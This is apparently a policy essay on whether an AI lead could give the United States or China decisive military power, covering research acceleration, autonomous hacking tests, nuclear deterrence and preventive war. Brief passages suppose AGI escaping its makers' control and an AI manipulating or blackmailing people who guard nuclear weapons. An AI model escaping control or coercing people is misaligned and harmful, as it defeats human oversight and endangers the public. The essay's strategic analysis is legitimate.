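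The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

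If the fourfold growth above happened at twice the pace, *G* would be about 16 and a six-month lead would make a gap of 4. This conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark scores, while Eth and Davidson measured software efficiency. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

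Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely on benchmarks, and real work is messier. He compared extrapolated benchmark results with reports from OpenAI's and Google's own offices on how long a task AI can do with 80% success. The extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason to distrust dates for full automation, but it is a weaker objection to METR, because enough agents could still double the pace of research even if each can only handle tasks of a few hours.

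The second condition is that returns to research don't diminish too quickly. Economists measure this with *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research and *r* is 1.2, doubling the AI workforce makes the software more than twice as efficient. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so each round of improvement is bigger than the last. If *r* is 0.8, each round is smaller and the acceleration dies out. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A six-month lead would then equal about five years of progress at today's pace.

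A shortage of chips may well get in the way. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more researchers don't help if they are all waiting for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far thinking can replace experiments and got opposite answers from two models. In one, AI researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but in the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they hardly can. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, think there is too little data to decide between the two. Working at these companies gives them better information than most people have, but also a stake in how seriously governments take the companies' technology.

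If small experiments are enough, China could get an intelligence explosion from a few good ideas, even with fewer chips. If the experiments have to be large, the United States would keep its advantage because it has the most chips.

Training runs are another limit, since they can take three months or more. The limits are tighter outside AI. An AI agent can test a change to a program in minutes, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of special materials and complying with regulations all take time.

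### The Gulf War and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which had dug in, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20-to-30-year lead in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding.

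He then argues that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A one-year lead would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. So his claim that a lead of one to three years could be decisive follows from his assumption about speed, at least towards the upper end of that range. His claim about "mere months" requires much faster progress, because military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as normal for a six-month lead to be worth 25 years.

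Aschenbrenner thinks that in that case the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, before anyone has deployed them widely, because they could hack and shut down a rival's forces. That would avoid the slow process of building weapons, but success would depend on a few kinds of attack working completely the first time.

The Gulf War is a better example of using technology than of inventing it. The coalition's stealth aircraft and tanks had been in service for years, with trained crews. The coalition spent months moving its forces into place and more than five weeks bombing before the ground attack. A country that had only the blueprints for these weapons would have gained little from them in 1991. The country leading in AI would face the same delay between design and use. Suppose it has a six-month lead, and both it and the follower need two years to build and field what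 their AI designs. The leading country would have the new weapons to itself for six months, but the follower would have had two years to find out about them before they were fielded.

The Gulf War's outcome also fell well short of domination. The coalition had chosen limited aims, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Winning a battle is also much easier than governing a country afterwards, as the United States later learned in Iraq and Afghanistan against opponents with much worse technology. Whether AI would make occupation easy depends on how well it could automate repression, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about that.

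The atomic bomb is the closest thing to a real test of whether a lead in technology gives a state power over others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It used them to end a war with Japan, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin in those years. American leaders did not want to fight another world war, and they had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948. Sam Roggeveen writes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. On this view, the value of a lead in AI depends on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival when one of them gets it.

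Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence, unlike the bomb, could also do the manufacturing. He imagines robot factories that build more robot factories, and economic growth of tens of per cent a year. If two economies started out equal and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first would be ten times as big as the second after a decade. In a growth model by RAND economists that runs to 2045, embracing AI agents adds much less, about 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. With that advantage, one of two equal economies would take about twenty years to become twice as big as the other. That would matter a great deal in the long run, but it wouldn't let anyone conquer the world in the 2030s. The two forecasts differ so much mainly because nobody knows how quickly machines could take over physical work.

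### Five ways AGI could shift power

Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's report on AGI, argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. It would have to do particular, valuable jobs at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work at all. He names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China, and thinks all of them would work in complicated ways.

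The first is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, which is probably the most dependable source of power but usually a slow one. RAND researchers note that earlier transformative technologies took time to have their full economic effect. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change will matter as much as having the best models, so the two countries leading in AI may not gain the most from it.

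AGI could also give one country more influence over what people around the world read and believe. If most people got their news and advice from Chinese models, Beijing would have a kind of influence that no propaganda ministry has had. Other governments could restrict those models, much as China blocks foreign websites, and users could switch to other models. Beijing's influence seems likely to be strongest in countries that can't afford an alternative.

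New military capabilities are the third mechanism and the one closest to Bostrom's idea. Their effect depends heavily on what the other side can do with slightly worse AI, and also on what the capabilities are for. Chan and colleagues note that gains in areas where defence has the advantage could even increase stability.

The remaining two mechanisms could reduce the leader's power. AGI might escape its makers' control on a large scale, and the country that built it first could be the first to suffer. AGI could also have political effects, for example if it put millions of people out of work. Stokes wants Washington to prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, so that it doesn't weaken social cohesion. The Chinese government would have the same problem if it automated factories faster than it could find the workers something else to do.

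Stokes also warns that AGI might not arrive suddenly or visibly. A government could then have a lead without knowing it, or wrongly believe it was far behind.

### Followers and factories

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that anyone would have superintelligence to themselves for long. In a letter quoted by Roggeveen, Wang writes that Chinese companies are behind American ones, "but not by years", and would probably follow closely if an American company built it first. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. A Chinese monopoly should be just as hard to keep, and perhaps harder, because American companies have more computing power to help them catch up.

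The size of recent leads supports Wang's argument. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. Even with hundredfold growth a year, a four-month lead is less than a fivefold gap.

Espionage would shorten leads further. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key methods behind a new model in a one-hour call. His point is that labs need better security, but it also suggests that a lead in ideas is hard to keep. A lead in chips and factories is easier to keep because a rival can't acquire factories by spying.

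Others think it is a mistake to focus on the race to build the best model. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes simultaneous contests over the best models, the computers that run them, the standards and products other countries adopt, and the use of AI in machines. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He found that by January the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally on everyday tasks like summarising documents or writing routine code. He expects an "asymmetric" world in which the United States leads in the most advanced services while China gains ground in cheap models abroad and in AI for factories and infrastructure.

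This argument is persuasive about AI as it was at the start of the year, but less so about superintelligence, which might be good at the things that slow adoption, such as redesigning a factory or retraining its staff. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* puts first the question of whether AI will improve itself far beyond human ability or hit limits and stay uneven. Kahl's argument fits the second possibility much better.

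The adoption argument can also make a Chinese lead look more dangerous. If the hard part is manufacturing what has been designed, China has an advantage because it has more factories. Wang thinks China might do better than the United States once computing power stops being the main bottleneck. A shortage of factories could limit an American lead in superintelligence more than a Chinese one.

### When a lead feeds itself

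The main reply to these doubts is that countries behind in earlier technologies caught up because the leader's advantage did little to help it pull further ahead. Having better steel mills, for example, did little to help a country discover better ways of making steel. But if AI does the research that improves AI, the leader might improve its systems faster than rivals can copy them.

Sytsma has worked out when this would happen in an economic model of a leader and a follower. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it. Leaving out hardware and the initial head start, the gaps change as follows:

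- rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *βz*
- rate of change of *z* = *ρx* + *bz*

*a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself, and they are negative if imitation shrinks the gap. *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, for example by supplying data, and *ρ* is how strongly improving the AI widens its use. When *a* and *b* are both negative, the lead fades if *βρ* is smaller than *ab* and grows if it is larger. In one of Sytsma's examples, imitation removes gaps at a rate of 25% a year and the feedback is weak (*β* = 0.05, *ρ* = 0.1), so the follower catches up. In another, the imitation rate is 20% but the feedback is strong (*β* = *ρ* = 0.9), so the lead keeps growing. If *a* is positive, meaning that better AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, the lead grows whatever the other values are.

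Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which one side had a head start of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly changed how often the two sides diverged, so a short lead is not necessarily harmless.

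These percentages are not probabilities, however, because they depend on the values Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, which made AI self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive *a*. In the model, a gap that large therefore largely depends on AI being self-reinforcing, but the results provide little evidence of how likely that is. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances, which weaker countries have often formed against a country that was getting too strong.

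Even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap, which gives a rival a long time to respond. Sytsma also notes that economic dominance is not the same as being able to coerce others. Military technology might advance faster than national income, but anyone who thinks a lead of months would be decisive has to assume that it will.

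The evidence does not yet show whether AI leads reinforce themselves. If American research has doubled its pace and Chinese companies are still the same number of months behind, they must have doubled theirs too, and the capability gap has grown even though the lead in months hasn't. It would be a better sign that *a* is positive if the lead in months grew while chips, spying and access to American models stayed the same.

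By the time that sign was clear, it might be too late for the follower to do much. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and construction once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one.

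## What superintelligence could add to weapons

How quickly a lead in AI became a military advantage would depend on the weapon. A state could use a better hacking model immediately, but it would need time to manufacture drones. Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle, because a country that has lost every battle can still use them to destroy the winner's cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by wrecking their power grids and communications in a single attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise their nuclear weapons. Only the second comes close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in military drones, and Wang's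 company sold AI to the Pentagon, so both had a stake in how seriously governments take such weapons.

### Hacking

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, provides the best public evidence of what AI can do alone against a well-built network. The institute, a government body, builds imitation company networks and lets models try to take them over without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

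The December test used a much harder network, called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The designers had left a weak path for models to find in earlier networks, but they left none in this one. The AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before.

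Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A state that owned such a model would also switch off the safeguards, so for military purposes only the missing security team and the head start inflate the result.

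Real equipment also seems harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI still rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute thinks its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

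If only Beijing had such a model, it might be able to break into systems that other countries' models could not. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded, so a fairly small gap between two models can decide whether an attack on a particular target works. At $168 each, ten thousand attacks would cost about $1.7 million, though real defenders would raise the cost, and the first detected break-ins would put other targets on guard.

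A monopoly on the best hacking models would probably be short. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a February estimate by the AI Security Institute that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a country with a six-month lead could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival. Newer models have since beaten the trend. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The institute later measured smaller gaps, but warned that open models might not match the recent jumps as quickly.

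A lead of a few months could be enough to do lasting damage, because hackers who get into a network can leave hidden ways back in. China could prepare access to ports, power companies and military suppliers while it was ahead, and use it in a crisis years later. But it wouldn't know how much of that access still worked, and engineers can usually repair what hackers break. A blackout helps an invasion fleet if the ships are already at sea, but China would still need troops to occupy territory.

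A defender with the same model can find the same flaws and fix them. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But one of the agency's senior technical officials thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That seems right for hospitals and water companies, which can't risk letting an AI agent change systems that have to keep running.

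The cyberattacks that have increased so far are unsophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, and the attackers often used cheap open models (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Chinese state hackers have used AI without China leading its development. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign carried out mostly with its model, Claude, and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues in the same document for more spending on them.

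In an essay for RAND, part of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon writes that if both sides are good at hacking, neither can be confident that its own weapons and communications will work when needed. This might make both a little less willing to start a war. If only one side could clear out its rival's hackers and also disable its rival's command networks, its conventional forces would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon did not know whether that was realistic. It is easier to imagine after Zero Energy, although an unguarded company network is very different from a military one.

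### Reading other countries' secrets

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them and users have to switch to different methods. The companies say that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use other mathematics, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They are keeping the details secret.

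The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a 2 December notice in which the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true if the attack is expensive, since a spy agency will pay far more than a criminal to read a few important messages.

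A government that alone had found such a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. It could read the traffic it intercepted, and perhaps messages it had stored for years. If the weakness affected digital signatures, the government could also pass off its own software as a genuine update from a trusted company. Britain had a similar advantage in the Second World War, when it read German Enigma messages. It had to be careful about acting on what it learned, so that Germany wouldn't become suspicious and change its ciphers. The information helped the Allies greatly, but they still needed armies to make use of it.

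A secret discovery is more valuable because a replacement takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years and still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. Most governments and banks have older and more varied systems, so they will probably need longer. Without a warning, they wouldn't have started to hurry.

However, two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a state could not expect to be the only one that knew of such weaknesses for long, because a rival with a slightly weaker model would soon find them too. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement similarly remarks that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

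### Drones and "intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide modern military history into three stages. Mechanisation gave armies tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatisation" connected them to sensors and to each other through networks. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI takes over much of the work of finding targets, planning operations and steering unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. PLA theorists think the side that understands the battle sooner and decides faster will win by hitting the command posts, data links and supply lines that hold an enemy's forces together.

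AI particularly appeals to the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Its own publications have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make decisions in battle. A system that recommends what to do could make up for some of that inexperience, but officers who can't judge a battle will also struggle to tell when its advice is bad.

The PLA is buying commercial AI to experiment with. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one mentioned Alibaba's. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA can use them without the company's involvement. Procurement notices and trade-show vehicles are much better evidence of what the PLA wants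 than of what its units can do.

According to the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China's military, China is investing in AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and propaganda. The report also concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That date is a readiness goal for the PLA and doesn't mean Beijing has decided to attack.

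China is well ahead in drone production. One Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's civilian drones, and many drone makers elsewhere depend on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters in November 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was then buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million over the next two or three years. The difference is clearly large, but the ratio of at least 160 to one implied by these figures overstates it, because it compares what all of China's industry could make with what one American service bought.

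Most military drones today have a human pilot, and an enemy can stop many of them by jamming the radio link. Software that recognises a target and steers the last stretch without a pilot gets round the jamming. A much smarter system could let thousands of drones work together and change plans as some are lost. But a superintelligent model would run in a data centre, not on the chip in a small drone, which uses only a few watts. If jamming cuts the drones off from the data centre, they have only the smaller programs they carry. Superintelligence would therefore contribute most before the battle, by designing the drones, writing those programs and organising the factories.

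The need to manufacture weapons would slow superintelligence's effect on them. Fearon uses drone swarms as an example of how even a brilliant idea needs production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. China already has the production lines, so superintelligence would probably improve its drone forces faster than American ones.

China would need more than large numbers of drones to take Taiwan. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, several times the range of the small quadcopters that dominate the fighting in Ukraine, so China would need larger drones or ships to carry the small ones. Fearon thinks better targeting usually favours the defender, because an attacker has to leave cover and cross open ground. Crossing open water would leave an attacker even more exposed. But he also thinks superhuman targeting could help China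 knock out American bases and ships in the western Pacific early in a war. He suggests spreading those forces out and keeping them moving, which would work only if the United States had time to do it.

Speed is also dangerous in itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the same Perry World House collection, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than any human can intervene.

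### Why nuclear retaliation keeps the peace

A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. An enemy then gains nothing by attacking first, even if it destroys armies and air bases, because it will lose its own cities. To make sure some weapons survive, nuclear states put them on submarines, on mobile launchers, or in large numbers of hardened silos.

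Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed what military strength is for. In earlier wars between great powers, the stronger side won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its enemies' economies, but none of them can safely invade it. On this view, China still couldn't conquer the United States even if superintelligence gave it the best army and the largest economy in history.

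The argument is much less reassuring for Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines, which have no nuclear weapons and depend on American help. If China won the conventional battle for Taiwan, Washington would have to decide whether to risk American cities for the island, and Beijing probably cares more about Taiwan than Washington does. Military dominance below the nuclear level could therefore be enough for China to control much of East Asia, even if nuclear deterrence worked perfectly.

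To go further, China would have to destroy nearly all American nuclear weapons before anyone launched them, or stop those that were launched. Destroying them all is hard because the chance of missing at least one rises with the number of targets. If a state attacks *n* launchers and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it destroys all of them with probability *p*^*n*. With 100 launchers and a 99% chance of destroying each, the probability of destroying all of them is only 37%. To raise that to 90%, the state would need about a 99.9% chance against each launcher.

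The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that launchers fail independently. If one flaw disabled the whole command system, all the launchers would fail together. Cyberattacks on command systems are therefore a different kind of threat from better missiles, and a clever enough AI might do more to improve cyberattacks than to improve missiles.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

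The United States keeps more than half of its deployed strategic warheads on its fourteen ballistic-missile submarines, while China relies more on silos and mobile launchers. A "transparent ocean", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for a sea in which submarines can't hide, would therefore hurt the United States more, and a way to track mobile launchers would hurt China more.

Navies find submarines mainly by sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. Navies can also look for the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported sea trials in which a Chinese team hung a very sensitive "quantum" magnetometer below a drone. The trials tested how accurately the device measured magnetic fields, which is much easier than finding a submarine whose crew is trying to avoid detection.

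Better instruments extend detection range only slowly, because a hull's magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance. An instrument has to be a thousand times as sensitive to detect the hull ten times as far away. Data processing helps even less. If a computer combines the readings of *N* identical sensors in one place, random noise falls by a factor of √*N*, so the detection range grows only as *N*^(1/6). A million sensors would reach ten times as far as one.

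Spreading the sensors out works better. A submarine that leaves a known position at 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 620,000 square kilometres a day later, an area larger than France. Even if each sensor could detect a hull one kilometre away, a generous assumption, covering that circle would take about 200,000 fixed sensors. A hundred drones flying at 200 kilometres an hour could sweep the same area in about 16 hours. The submarine would keep moving in the meantime, and the drones would also detect wrecks and magnetic rocks, though AI would be good at sorting these false signals from real ones. The search depends as much on the number of drones as on intelligence, and China is good at making drones. The United States could respond by shooting them down, using decoys or keeping its submarines further from China.

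Mobile launchers move more slowly but have more places to hide. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep every truck in view until impact and correct its missiles' course in flight. Satellites, drones and AI make this more feasible each year, but tunnels, bad weather and cheap decoys make it harder.

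Fearon relies partly on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain signals, some of them deliberately false, may be beyond any computer. Proofs that a problem is too hard for computers usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so they may not rule out good guesses. But good guesses are not enough against a hundred launchers, and the attacker can't rehearse. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance that a plan with thousands of uncertain, untested steps would work.

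He also lists ways to make the attacker's job harder, such as adding decoys or hiding weapons in remote orbits. A colleague of his suggested putting missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

### Missile defence and command systems

A missile defence would also cancel an opponent's deterrent if it were nearly perfect, but one that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. The attacker can send decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or warheads that partly circle the Earth and arrive from an unexpected direction. If these failed, Fearon suggests, it could smuggle in small nuclear devices as criminals smuggle drugs, or deliver them with underwater drones. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

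A first strike and a missile defence would work together, so neither would need to be perfect. Fearon, by contrast, says that superintelligence would have to provide either a successful first strike or a near-perfect defence. If the United States had 1,700 warheads ready to use, a strike destroyed 95% of them and a defence stopped 90% of the rest, eight or nine would get through and could kill millions of people. It is hard to think of anything Beijing would want enough to accept that. If the number fell to one or none, a reckless leader might be tempted to attack.

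The attacker's remaining option is to block the order to retaliate. To prevent this, Fearon proposes isolating command systems more thoroughly from other networks and using codes printed on paper. He also notes that this kind of damage is temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact. Some countries have prepared for losing contact altogether. British missile submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists.

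Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, or their leaders. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone who can assume the AI has any power they like can defeat any countermeasure. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't manipulate or blackmail these people.

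A more practical objection to his essay is that new submarines, decoys and separate command networks take years to build. If military technology advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, the country that was behind might know exactly what to do and still not finish in time. The leader would have to build its sensors and interceptors too, which gives the follower some protection. A cyberattack on command systems needs the least construction of these methods, so a sudden lead looks most dangerous there.

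### If a country only believes its weapons are vulnerable

Fearon mainly asks whether a disarming attack would work. Deterrence also depends on what governments believe, and a government can't easily check whether its deterrent is safe. An enemy that has learned to track that government's submarines will keep this secret. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems.

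The uncertainty that holds back an attacker can frighten a defender. A 1% chance that a first strike would fail may deter one leader, but a 1% chance that his own missiles would not survive may worry his rival just as much, especially in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in the two sides' fear of each other during a crisis. Brundage is more worried, because the superpowers took many years to learn how to live with nuclear weapons and AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

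Measures that protect a deterrent can also make an accident more likely. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI could lead to arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives. China is already changing its forces for other reasons. The Pentagon's 2025 report put its stockpile in the low 600s and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also described Chinese work on an "early warning counterstrike", which means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This protects missiles in silos from a first strike, but it leaves only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

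A government that was falling behind in AI might go further and automate nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the "dead hand", that could pass on the order to retaliate if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues think such automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They would rely on inferior AI to judge whether they were under attack, and a rival's better AI might be able to fool it.

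## Why a wide gap in AI could provoke sabotage or war

A government that expected its rival to become unbeatable might attack while it still could, even without proof that superintelligence wins wars and even if the rival had threatened no one. Some writers therefore think that AI much smarter than a competitor's is destabilising before anyone has used it. Rendall and colleagues connect this worry to an idea that dates back to Thucydides, that wars come from some countries growing faster than others.

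A wide gap could lead to violence in at least three ways. The country that is behind might fear a coming shift in power, either country might misjudge who is ahead, and both might have too little time to think in a crisis. Measures that reduce one of these problems can worsen another.

### The fear of a coming power shift

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that one reason rational governments sometimes fight anyway is that no higher authority enforces their deals. This matters most when one side is about to become much stronger, because once it does, it will have no reason to keep to terms it accepted when it was weak.

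Fearon's model has a rising state and a declining state that divide something worth 1 in every period, say a year. If they fight, the winner gets all of it from then on. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning now and *p′* from next year onwards, and war costs it *c*. It values anything it gets next year at *d* times the same thing today, so getting everything forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). Its two options are then worth:

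- fighting now: *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*
- the best possible peace: 1 + *d* × (the larger of 0 and *p′*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

The 1 in the second line is the most the rising state can offer this year, which is everything in dispute. From next year it will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting, and nothing if the losses from fighting would outweigh the gains. It might sincerely want to promise more, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep the promise.

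With *d* = 0.9, getting everything forever is worth 10. Three examples all assume that the declining state has an even chance of winning today, but they give different results.

| Chance of winning later (*p′*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Value of best peace | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 45% | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | No |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 1 | No |

When war costs 1, the declining state attacks if it expects its chances of winning to fall below about 43% within a year. A much larger decline can happen without war if it is slow. If the state's chances fell from 50% to 10% in eight yearly steps of five percentage points, it would never attack, because the rising state could concede enough each year to make up for the next step. Powell (2006) found that preventive war and several other bargaining failures share the same basic mechanism, in which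 power shifts faster than concessions can compensate for. An intelligence explosion could compress a decline that would normally take decades into a year or two.

In the last row, war isn't worthwhile because the losses from fighting equal half the value of everything at stake. The formula includes the zero because a state can't lose more than the whole prize. Fearon's published condition omits it, so it would wrongly predict an attack here.

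Nuclear weapons greatly increase the harm an attacker could suffer. If that harm exceeded 9 units, the declining state would not attack even if it were certain to win. However, an attack usually brings only a risk of nuclear war. Suppose nuclear war would do the attacker 100 units of harm, ten times the value of the whole prize, and the attack itself would do 1. The state facing a fall from 50% to 10% would still attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below 3%. Nuclear weapons therefore strongly discourage open war over AI but do much less to deter a small attack that seems unlikely to escalate. The risk a state will accept also depends on what is at stake. If leaders in Beijing thought that American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule, they would accept risks that they would never take over a trade dispute.

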